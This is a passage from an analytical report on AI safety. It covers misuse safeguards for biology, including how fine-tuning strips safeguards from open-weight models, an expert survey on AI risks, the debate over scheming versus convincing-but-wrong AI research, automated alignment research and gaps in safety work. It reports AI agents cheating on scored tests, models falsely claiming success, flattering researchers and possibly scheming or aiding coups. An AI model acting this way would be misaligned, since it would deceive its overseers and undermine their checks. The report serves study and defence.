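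The virologists were furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Three months later, 65 of the 77 took a second survey after learning the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it, and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was small partly because this risk doesn't depend only on beginners with chatbots; the question counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks, for example.

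The Forecasting Research Institute also asked what annual outbreak risk people would estimate if a repeat of the trial found a larger effect. The median estimate was 0.7% if a quarter of the group with AI and 5% of the other group succeeded. It was 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded, close to the 1.25% that the earlier panel gave for a world where AI lets half of non-experts make influenza.

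Forecasters did not expect that world to arrive soon. Their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the risk rises evenly as the success rate goes from 5% to 25%, a rate of 11% implies an annual risk of about 0.4%. AI's help to beginners would then add only about 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk by 2030, which is the most that perfect safeguards could remove. The earlier study's much larger benefit of 0.85 points applies to a world where amateurs are far more capable.

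These forecasts could easily be too low, because forecasters have badly underestimated AI on written tests. The trial also provides little evidence about people with laboratory experience. Critics of its focus on novices argue that help for trained biologists matters more for existential risk. They seem right, because trained biologists already have the manual skill that the novices lacked and may need only the kind of advice that AI gives well.

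### Models that anyone can download

The first measure in the forecasting study assumed that the most capable models would be closed, meaning users can reach them only through the company that runs them. The company can monitor requests, block some and ban users. It has no such control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares how often models refuse questions about dangerous biological topics. Refusal rates ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. A few highly capable closed models had the strongest protections, while every open-weight model tested refused less than half of the questions.

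That figure probably overstates the protection in open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further on new examples) has removed safeguards from open-weight models and restored access to hazardous information about pandemic agents. One proposed defense for open models of genetic sequences alters the weights to make fine-tuning less effective at recovering restricted knowledge about viruses, without changing how the model initially behaves. This could make misuse slower and more expensive, but it doesn't restore the developer's control over the model.

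SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones in capability. If a dangerous skill first appears in a closed model in January, an open model will probably have it by May. The closed model's safeguards therefore mostly delay the danger from a determined group. They still give governments and companies those four months to prepare, and they continue to stop people who don't know about the open model or can't run it.

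Safeguards can prevent far fewer attacks when blocked attackers switch to other models. Suppose 40% of AI-assisted attackers would use a closed model, 40% an open-weight model and 20% a specialized biological tool. Safeguards that stop 90% of attempts with closed models would prevent 36% of all these attacks. But if half of the blocked attackers switched to an open-weight model and did just as well with it, the safeguards would prevent only 18%.

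Closed models also leak some useful information. In the computer study, nearly 90% of participants said safeguards had posed no meaningful barrier to getting information with both beneficial and harmful uses. This is consistent with the high refusal rates SecureBio found for the most cautious models. An attacker needs answers about both growing cells and releasing a pathogen, but a company may refuse questions about release and still answer those about growing cells, which thousands of students ask for good reasons.

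### Specialized biological tools

Most public discussion of AI safeguards is about chatbots, but scientists also use AI tools trained on biological data, for example to design proteins or predict how a genetic change will affect an organism. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 375 such tools, which found that only 3% had any safeguards. Another study it cites found that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of these, or about 14% of all the highest-performing tools, were fully open source.

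Many of the 97% of tools without safeguards would be no use to someone building a weapon, so safeguards on them would achieve nothing. The share of dangerous tools that have safeguards would be a more useful measure of coverage, but the 3% figure at least shows that safeguards are rare.

Existing safeguards can be weak. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the American policy research center CSIS, describes Evo, a series of models for designing genetic sequences. The developers removed harmful viral data from the first model's training set, but users were able to add such data back by fine-tuning. According to CSIS, Evo is one of only a handful of biological design tools with any such protection.

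Rules written for chatbots often miss biological AI tools. Some governments require developers to report models that take more than a certain amount of computing power to train, because computing power predicts what a chatbot can do. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* notes that nobody knows how well it predicts what a biological tool can do, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. Voluntary agreements are also harder to reach for biological tools, because many research groups in different countries make them, whereas only a handful of companies make the most advanced chatbots.

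Biological tools usually require deep expertise, which has offered some protection until now, but AI agents may weaken that protection. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns that agents could coordinate several tools through a whole project, from planning experiments to running automated laboratories. Safeguards on chatbots therefore have another use, because an agent that refuses to operate a dangerous tool keeps beginners from using it. This benefit disappears if an open-weight agent can operate the tool equally well.

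Screening DNA orders has wider reach than safeguards on models because it applies whichever AI the customer used, and even if they used none. At a January 2026 workshop of the Federation of American Scientists (2026), experts agreed on the value of combining such screening with safeguards and access controls on AI models. But many companies had no legal duty to screen when TIME reported on the forecasting study. Companies that check orders against a list of known pathogens and toxins will also probably miss a new sequence that AI has designed to have the same effect as one on the list. The main US list has only 63 entries, according to CSIS. Someone using a biological design tool could therefore get past both measures in the forecasting study, because the tool has no safeguards against jailbreaking and its designs may not match anything on the list. This makes the forecast of 0.4% much more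 convincing for attackers who copy a known virus than for those who design a new one.

### A survey of 24 AI risks

No comparable study estimates how much particular safeguards affect the risk of takeover or concentrated power. The broadest evidence comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons and misaligned AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

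The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of people behind each estimate ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by late 2030, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organizations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". These are the mean probabilities of catastrophic harm for five of the risks:

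| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five were still above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%. The exact ranking means little because the confidence intervals overlap. Under business as usual, for example, the 95% interval is 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities and 12% to 25% for power centralization.

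These probabilities are high partly because the threshold for a catastrophe is low. More than a million deaths counted, but so did a financial loss of $100 billion, which is about a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. A power failure across several countries or a global loss of privacy also counted. If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts had to use the most severe level, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study. This helps explain why environmental harm got the same 12% as weapons and cyberattacks.

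The choice of experts may also have raised the estimates, because only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated it.

The researchers kept the mitigation scenario vague because they worried that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would steer the answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies, such as better safeguards on chatbots or an international treaty. The drop from 21.5% to 12% is therefore not an estimate of the effect of any particular measure.

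Calling the efforts "cost-effective" also implies that they work, so it would have been odd for an expert to answer that they achieve nothing. Estimates of average severity fell for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale. These drops are surprisingly similar for risks as different as toxic content and misaligned AI. The experts may have relied more on a general belief that sensible effort helps than on detailed judgments about each risk.

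The expected percentage reductions differ somewhat between threats. The experts expected mitigation to reduce catastrophes from competition between developers by more than half, but those from power centralization by only 39%. Some explained in their comments that the companies developing AI are also well placed to capture its benefits, which technical measures can't easily change. The researchers likewise say that measures built into a model can reduce several risks at once, such as cyberattacks and weapons development, but can't resolve problems caused by market structure.

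Adding up the 24 probabilities would give a meaningless result. The five business-as-usual figures in the table and the 12.8% for false information already come to about 107%. The categories also overlap, as in other lists of AI threats, so the same deaths could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and weapons.

The probability that at least one of the five risks still above 10% after mitigation leads to a catastrophe is unclear, because it depends on how the risks are related. It would be 12% if the five always occurred together, 46% if they were independent, and 58% if no two could happen in the same five years. The experts weren't asked about combinations, and since different experts rated different risks, nobody can work out the answer from the averages.

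### From fewer catastrophes to less existential risk

Even if the forecasts of a 68% cut in epidemics that kill 100,000 people are right, existential risk from pandemics may fall by less, because safeguards may mainly stop attackers who were unlikely to cause extinction anyway.

Suppose that, without safeguards, there would be 100 deliberate epidemics. Amateurs cause 99 of them, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in an existential catastrophe. A well-funded state program causes the other, which has a 1 in 100 chance. The state program accounts for about 91% of the existential risk. If safeguards stop 70% of the amateurs and don't affect the state program, the number of epidemics falls by 69% but the existential risk falls by only 6%.

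By Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics make up about a fifth of all existential risk. If the 68% cut applied in full to this risk, the two measures would remove about 14% of the total. If they reduced it by only 6%, they would remove about 1%.

The number of the worst epidemics could fall by more than 68% if DNA companies screen most carefully for the deadliest and most contagious agents. But state programs can make their own DNA, and their scientists need less help from a chatbot, so the existential risk from pandemics will probably fall by less than the number of epidemics does.

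The same problem affects the 24 risks in the Delphi study, which estimates the chance of a catastrophe but not the fraction of catastrophes that would be existential. If one in a hundred catastrophes from dangerous capabilities were existential, the 21.5% chance of catastrophe would imply an existential risk of about 0.2%. Suppose mitigation lowered the chance of catastrophe to 12% by preventing only the milder cases, such as cyberattacks that cost $100 billion and kill nobody. The existential risk would still be about 0.2%, because a larger fraction of the remaining catastrophes would be existential.

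It is hard to say how small that fraction might be, but one hint comes from forecasting tournaments cited in the study. They used a threshold of 800 million deaths and produced probabilities of 0.01–0.35% for the period up to 2030. The highest is about a sixtieth of the Delphi panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities. The tournaments and the panel had different forecasters, so the threshold may explain only part of the gap.

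## Do solutions for near-term AI work for later and different systems?

Nobody knows whether the methods that make present AI systems safer will work on superintelligence. Many researchers hope these methods won't need to, because early transformative AI could do the remaining safety research. In 2026, AI agents did well at safety research when a test could score their results, but did badly at open-ended AI research that people had to judge. This difference matters because much of the work of making superintelligence safe seems to need judgment. Superintelligence might also not be a language model, in which case some present methods would not apply to it.

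### Convincing research that is wrong

John Wentworth argues against AI control mainly on the grounds that scheming by early transformative AI, which control work targets, is a small part of existential risk. In most of the futures he fears, the early systems don't kill anyone, but they give people a wrong answer about how to make superintelligence safe, and people believe it.

His median path to catastrophe goes roughly like this:

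1. A company builds AI that can greatly speed up research, and its safety team asks the AI how to align superintelligence.
2. The AI produces an answer that looks good but is wrong. Wentworth calls such output "slop".
3. The team can't properly test the answer, because that would mean building a superintelligence, and a failed test could kill everyone.
4. The team believes it has solved the problem, so the company applies the solution and lets its AI improve itself.
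5. By the time anyone notices the mistake, it is too late to stop the result.

This path doesn't require an AI with hidden goals. In one variant, the AI flatters the researchers and finds clever arguments for their favorite ideas. In another, they ask the AI to attack its own proposal and get back reassuring arguments with subtle holes. Arguments that convince a few particular researchers are much easier to find than a real solution. The researchers could even correctly conclude that the AI isn't scheming and still get bad research from it.

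Wentworth illustrates the difficulty with AI-generated pictures of baby peacocks, which show tiny birds with fanned-out tails. Real peacock chicks look nothing like this, but a person who has never seen one can't easily tell. Someone has to look at a real chick to check, and no one can do the same for superintelligence until it exists.

Weak checking is dangerous because reviewers can end up accepting more bad proposals than good ones. Suppose one in five of the AI's proposals would work, and reviewers accept 95% of those that would work and 60% of those that wouldn't. Out of 100 proposals, they accept 19 good ones and 48 bad ones, so an accepted proposal has only a 28% chance of working. Asking the AI for more proposals gets the team an accepted one sooner but doesn't make it more reliable. If better checking meant that reviewers accepted only 10% of the bad proposals, an accepted one would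 have a 70% chance of working.

In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Abram Demski finds Wentworth's path plausible. A critic of the post objected that an AI that produces slop just doesn't work very well, and asked how it could build a superintelligence. Demski replied that developers can quickly test whether a change improves a model's performance and throw out the bad ideas, but they can't quickly test what the change will do several generations later. This seems right, and it means an AI could help build superintelligence even if it were useless for making it safe.

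The critic also thought it hardly matters whether the AI gives a convincing wrong answer or says "I don't know", because in either case people build superintelligence before they know how to align it. Demski thinks an honest "I don't know" would be much better, because it might persuade a company to stop. He accepts that this benefit disappears if the leading companies don't care whether their own AI thinks it is safe to continue.

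### Is scheming or bad research the bigger problem?

In his reply, Buck Shlegeris defended putting a substantial share of effort into AI control. He thinks that stopping early systems from escaping or massively sabotaging research is good on almost any view of what comes later, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who says people can ignore systems that deliberately work against them. He also thinks the slop problem is probably much harder to solve if the AI is scheming. Unlike an honest AI, which makes mistakes wherever it happens to be weak, a scheming AI can put them where reviewers are least likely to look.

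Wentworth doubts that scheming will be the main obstacle at that stage. The systems that matter most may arrive before there are huge numbers of AIs as clever as the greatest scientists. Reading an AI's written reasoning may still be enough to catch scheming, or scheming AIs may fail to cooperate with one another. He argues that if slop and scheming both stay near the levels he saw in the models of early 2025, slop will be by far the bigger barrier to using AI for safety research.

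That extrapolation is weaker now than when he made it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents can already do deliberate damage. But people discovered the attack, so it is poor evidence that early systems can hide their plans.

About eight months after the exchange, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found the point they disagreed about but had never argued it out. They disagreed about how likely scheming is and how hard it is to fix, compared with research that nobody can check. Suppose one person expects early AI to scheme in half of all futures and developers to miss it half the time, which puts undetected scheming in 25% of futures. Another person expects scheming in 10% of futures and developers to miss it one time in ten, which gives 1%. If both expect convincing but wrong research to ruin 15% of futures, they will prioritize different problems even though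 both did the arithmetic correctly.

### Handing the work to AI near human level

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt, suggests that humans may not need to solve the problem of superintelligence themselves if they have trustworthy AI, roughly as capable as top human experts, that can take over the work. This work would include safety research, handling outside dangers and deciding whether to build anything smarter. People would keep control of longer-term questions, such as how to govern the world.

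Such AI must not scheme. It must also try hard and do well at confusing, open-ended work that no human can effectively check, and show good judgment where feedback is poor or absent. Greenblatt would hand over to systems only slightly more capable than necessary, because he expects smarter ones to be more likely to scheme and harder to oversee.

Greenblatt hopes that AI that is trustworthy enough, even if imperfect, will make its successors more trustworthy, a condition he calls the "Basin of Good Deference". Suppose each generation builds the next, and the first handover has a 5% chance of going fatally wrong. If the risk stays at 5%, the chance that ten handovers all succeed is 60%. If the risk halves with each generation, that chance is about 90%. If it doubles each time, the chance that even five handovers all succeed is only 8%. The plan therefore depends heavily on whether safety improves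 faster than the problem gets harder.

Time also matters. Greenblatt thinks these systems might work more than 30 times as fast as people, so they could do over two and a half years of thinking in a month, though compute-heavy experiments would speed up less. If the handover starts well and the AIs have perhaps a month's lead over rivals and other dangers, he tentatively puts the chance that they then manage the risks at more than 90%. That estimate depends heavily on the handover starting well. His essay mostly assumes that people have already dealt with scheming, which he considers a large fraction of the difficulty, and he says that a rushed handover would carry huge risks. In an earlier exchange, he wanted more than three years between reaching such AI and having to build anything substantially smarter. He also admitted having no amazing proposals for making AI this trustworthy, beyond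 doing a great deal of research with AI's help.

Wentworth considered a version with many generations between early AI and superintelligence. He thinks the same problem remains, because each generation has to solve alignment for the next, and humans have to get the first one to start the chain properly. Greenblatt's best answer is that people can at least roughly follow what an AI near human level is doing. He also suggests testing it on problems, perhaps from string theory, that feel like hard-to-check philosophy but have answers experts can check.

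This makes the task for humans smaller, which is an advantage. But humans still have to get an AI to do good work where nobody can check it, and this is where Wentworth expects failure.

### Safety research that a test can score

Researchers have studied the problem of checking a smarter system in miniature since at least 2023, when Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published their work on weak-to-strong generalization. Humans will be weak supervisors of superintelligence, so they had a small language model supervise a larger one. They first trained the small model on correct answers. They then used its answers, mistakes included, to train the large model. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the ceiling. Their measure of success was:

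performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling is 85%, the student has recovered 60% of the gap. The students usually did better than their supervisors but fell short of the ceiling. A student can do better because it may already be able to do the task and need only a hint about which task it is. It can ignore the supervisor's scattered mistakes, but it may learn mistakes the supervisor makes consistently.

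The measure works only because somebody has the correct answers. With superintelligence, nobody will have them, so nobody will be able to calculate the ceiling or tell whether the student has improved on its supervisor or merely learned to disagree with it.

By 2026, researchers were using AI to improve this kind of training. To study whether language models could help align themselves, Anthropic built agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and revised their methods for training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision (*Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). Anthropic reports that the agents outperformed human researchers. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes another agent that automatically reduced failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and political bias.

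A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten kinds of bad behavior to reduce:

- sycophancy
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak
- following instructions hidden in the data a model processes
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success
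- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, chose a training method and tried it on a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings and tried again. On each test, the score was the fraction of the distance to perfect behavior that the method had covered:

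fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five tests. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. This stopped the agents from improving on one test and neglecting the others.

For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved behavior on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers.

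The comparison with humans was uneven because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it. The agents' result was also inflated by luck, since it was the best of about 150 scored methods for each failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so the agents could try far more ideas for the same money.

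A smaller experiment in the same study looks more like the handover Greenblatt has in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, the best version Sonnet 5 produced scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures. The version Anthropic released, after full safety training, scored 72%. The result is impressive, but the two models were only two points apart on a general capability index (156 and 158), so it provides little evidence about cases where the model being improved is far more capable than the one improving it.

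The study's results also suggest that its success depended on good tests. When the agents had only one test to improve on, their methods didn't carry over to other tests. The scoring program rejected any method that clearly damaged general abilities, but scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was small enough to be chance, but if the runs were independent, all ten would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times. This suggests real damage that the check was too coarse to catch.

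The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by running the same method again in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of these attempts produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as best. The count includes only cheating that the monitors caught, and the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Research that people have to judge

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on work much closer to ordinary science. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent, and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the agents' write-ups. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. Each agent had six days,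 $3,000 to spend on Claude Opus 4.8, and additional computing for experiments.

Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other dropped six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. Neither used half of its budget for the model.

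AI reviewers kept pointing out serious flaws, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. This closely resembles Wentworth's story about researchers who listen to reassuring arguments.

After several of its detectors failed, the second agent argued that no detector of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The same mistake could be fatal in safety research. An agent might conclude that a new system has no hidden goals because six tests found none.

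These results support Wentworth only in part. His scenario requires research that is wrong but convincing, and the expert graders saw what was wrong with these papers. The agents also reported their failures honestly and showed no sign of inventing results to get a better grade. But the graders had spent months on the same questions, and nobody will have comparable experience with a superintelligence.

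The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, which may be good news. If AI judges research better than it produces it, developers could use those judgments to train better AI researchers. Kirgis and colleagues can't yet tell whether the AI reviewers recognized quality, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written both. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for thinking runaway self-improvement is unlikely anytime soon. They repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research. Earlier trial runs with less reasoning had produced worse papers, so stronger models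 might do better. The study is evidence about AI in mid-2026, and its findings may not hold for long.

### Why success may not carry over

An agent that becomes very good at tasks with a score might also become good at tasks without one, as people often do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this will happen reliably, even if the agents aren't scheming.

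A task is crisp if experts can reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it has no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People can recognize a bus in a picture, for instance, though nobody can say exactly what makes the picture show one. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones where human judgment is systematically wrong. For example, researchers must decide what an honesty test on a present model implies about a more capable one, and they can't put the more capable model in a position to do serious harm just to find out.

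Researchers must also combine many findings into one estimate of whether the next system is safe. Suppose ten papers each give moderate evidence that a new system isn't scheming, and all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems form goals. Together they seem to reduce the chance of scheming from 50% to 0.1%. If the theory is false, the papers provide no evidence and the chance is still 50%. A reader who gives the theory a 20% chance of being false should put the risk at about 10% (0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50%), a hundred times the figure the papers seemed to support, even if no single paper contains an error.

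Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to spot, partly because AI is trained on human approval. Suppose a model makes 100 kinds of mistake, and its human graders notice 90 of them. Training removes those 90, which improves the model a lot but leaves only the ten that the graders miss. Copies of the same model will also tend to repeat the same errors, and they may produce more research than people have time to read, or use arguments that people can't follow.

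Current models already make errors of this sort when tasks get hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People caught these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, which they usually would not know about an alignment problem.

In most sciences, later experiments correct bad judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. They gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity, and the mistake did little harm. If a company wrongly concludes that a superintelligence is safe, it may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

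Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train AI for tasks that people judge poorly. Developers could train it on a similar task that they can score, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it also learns to design better tests. But to confirm that it has, they must be able to recognize a better test. They could also break a hard question into parts that are easier to judge, for instance in an AI debate where a human settles only the point that decides the disagreement. Some of those parts will still need difficult judgment, and present methods don't specify how to combine the answers when their errors are correlated.

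This argument shows that good results on checkable tasks are weak evidence that the skill will carry over, but it doesn't prove that the skill won't. Chen and colleagues agree that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

### If superintelligence is not a language model

All of these experiments used language models. If superintelligence is a larger and better language model, developers could at least try many present methods on it. They could still read some of its reasoning, test it in conversation and train it on examples of good behavior. The results from models 4.7 times larger are modest evidence that training methods keep working as models grow.

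Solutions for near-term AI might stop working if later models work differently. Wentworth imagines a language model that thinks for thousands of times longer than present ones before it answers. Its written reasoning would be more like the records of a whole society than one person's notes, and nobody could read more than a tiny part. Some passages would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole were well behaved. Harmless passages would also be weak evidence that the system was well behaved, just as a charity can produce endless discussions about reducing poverty and have entirely different effects.

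Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects a bigger change. He thinks language models will probably not lead to superintelligence, and that the danger will come from systems that learn more like the human brain does. Such a system would keep learning from its own experience, build its own picture of the world and pursue whatever goals its reward signal had trained into it. Language models get much of their behavior, including some human habits and values, from imitating human writing, but a brain-like system might have no such starting point. Byrnes also thinks it could go from unimpressive to superhuman quickly and without enormous amounts of computing power, leaving little time to adapt old safeguards.

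Several present methods rely on features that such a system might lack:

| Present method | What it relies on | If advanced AI learns like a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the model's reasoning | The model does some of its thinking in words | Its thoughts may have no readable form |
| Training on examples of good behavior | The model can imitate people it has read about | Its goals come mainly from its reward signal |
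| Testing a model before release | The model stays much the same afterwards | It keeps learning, so old results go out of date |
| Securing computers and limiting access | The system needs computers and permissions | Much the same, until the system can defeat the security |

The two kinds of system are less distinct than they appear in the table. Companies already train language models with rewards for completing tasks, and more of this training could weaken the habits they learned from human writing. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements would last through extensive training of this kind. Byrnes's worry could therefore partly come true even if language models remain the basis of advanced AI.

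How much of the risk a solution for language models covers depends on both the chance that advanced AI will be a language model and how dangerous language models are relative to other systems. Suppose there is an 80% chance that superintelligence will be a language model, with a 20% risk of catastrophe if it is. If it is something else, the risk is 60%, because researchers are less prepared. Language models then account for 16 percentage points of risk (0.8 × 20%) and other systems for 12 (0.2 × 60%). A solution that halves the risk from language models and does nothing about other systems removes 8 of the 28 points, or 29% of the total. An estimate based only on the 80% chance would be 40% (half of 80%).

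### The case for working on present systems anyway

Researchers can run experiments only on systems that exist. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, it will probably have a lot in common with present language models, and researchers will have less time to start again than if it arrived later. A group that waits until it knows the final design may have no time left to study it.

Safety work on language models could matter even if Byrnes is right about what comes next. People may well use language models to invent the new kind of system and to look for ways to make it safe. How trustworthy those models are would then affect the result, even if none of the methods used on them carried over. The argument is weaker if a small group could build a brain-like system without much help from AI.

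One reply to Wentworth suggested that AI more capable than today's but short of superintelligence could produce convincing evidence that racing ahead is dangerous, and that companies and governments might then take precautions they would refuse now. Some work on present systems is also justified even if it doesn't apply to later ones, such as safeguards that stop people from using chatbots to help make weapons.

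Wentworth says that most work on present systems seems unlikely to carry over even to fairly small changes in AI, let alone to superintelligence. He adds that control researchers mostly say they don't expect their methods to work that far ahead. He also warns that people who become good at managing early systems may wrongly believe they can manage later ones.

Some experiments on present systems could answer part of that criticism, because they test whether solutions transfer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts supervise AI on work that experts can grade. The non-experts stand in for humans facing a superintelligence, and the experts check whether the supervision worked or only made the non-experts more confident. Researchers could also give an agent the notes and code from a finished project that is too recent for it to know about, and see whether it reaches the right conclusions.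 Or one team could hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI's help. Developers could then measure how often errors go undetected, at least for errors that people can think of planting.

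## Which threats does current safety work leave uncovered?

Most AI safety research is meant to make individual AI systems do what their developers intend. Much less work addresses coups, war between states or gradual disempowerment, which could all happen even if that research succeeded. Slowing AI development could give people more time to deal with all of these threats, but it would be hard to achieve and might make some of them worse.

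### Which solutions act on which threats

The table compares seven kinds of solution with the six routes to catastrophe. "Direct" means the solution blocks or weakens a step in the route. "Indirect" means it helps another safeguard work or makes the conditions for the route less common. A question mark means the entry is open to serious dispute. The entries are rough judgments about whether a solution acts on a threat, not how well it works.

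| Solution | One superintelligence takes over | Many systems slip out of control | Weapons of mass death | A small group seizes power | Gradual disempowerment | War or collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Direct | Direct | Indirect | Indirect? | Indirect? | Indirect? |
| Misuse safeguards | Indirect? | None | Direct | Indirect | None | Indirect |
| Information security | Indirect | None | Indirect | Direct? | None | Indirect? |
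| Limits on who may command powerful AI | None | None | Indirect | Direct | Indirect | Indirect |
| International agreements | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Direct |
| Slowing development | Direct? | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect? | Indirect? | Indirect? |
| Resilience measures, such as pandemic defenses | Indirect? | Direct? | Direct | None | None | Direct |

Gradual disempowerment is the only threat in this report that no current safety work targets directly. Treaties, slower development and limits on who commands AI could ease the pressure to replace people, but none of them gives governments or companies a new reason to look after people whose work they no longer need. Kulveit et al. acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

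Alignment training could help prevent a coup or make one easier, depending on whom developers train the AI to obey. A system that puts the law above its owner might refuse to take part, while one that puts its owner first would readily help its owner seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore recommends rules for the legitimate use of AI, along with technical measures to enforce them, such as alignment audits and information security. Good security makes it harder for an outsider or a junior employee to plant a hidden loyalty in a model, but it does much less to stop an executive who controls the security team.

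Security's effect on the risk of war is also disputed. A government that can't steal its rival's model or see what the rival is building may become more afraid of falling behind.

Screening DNA orders and stockpiling vaccines would deny a hostile AI one way of killing people, but a superintelligence could look for another. Food reserves and equipment that works without AI would help survivors rebuild after many systems failed at once, but they would be no use in Christiano's "whimper" scenario, where nothing visibly breaks.

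The rows also overlap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists training a model to refuse dangerous requests as a form of behavioral alignment, although it is meant to prevent misuse. The same brief warns that one company's safeguards may become obsolete when another developer trains an equally capable model without safeguards. Controls on laboratory supplies, such as DNA screening, would still work in that case.

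### Where the research goes

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts 80 safety research papers published between January 2022 and July 2024 by the three leading AI companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers, writing for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, then put each paper in the single category that fitted best.

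Of the papers, 39% were about better ways of training models on human feedback, and 24% were about interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model. Only one paper involved building a deliberately misaligned model to test safety methods on. None dealt with the risks of many AI systems interacting, or with controlling AI systems that developers don't trust.

Delaney and colleagues also asked which research the companies had business reasons to do. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot more useful and less likely to embarrass its owner, so companies would probably pay for it anyway. Delaney and colleagues saw no such incentive for multi-agent safety, deliberately misaligned test models, or "safety by design", which includes formal proofs that a system will behave in a certain way. They expected progress in these areas to be slow without money or effort from outside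 the companies.

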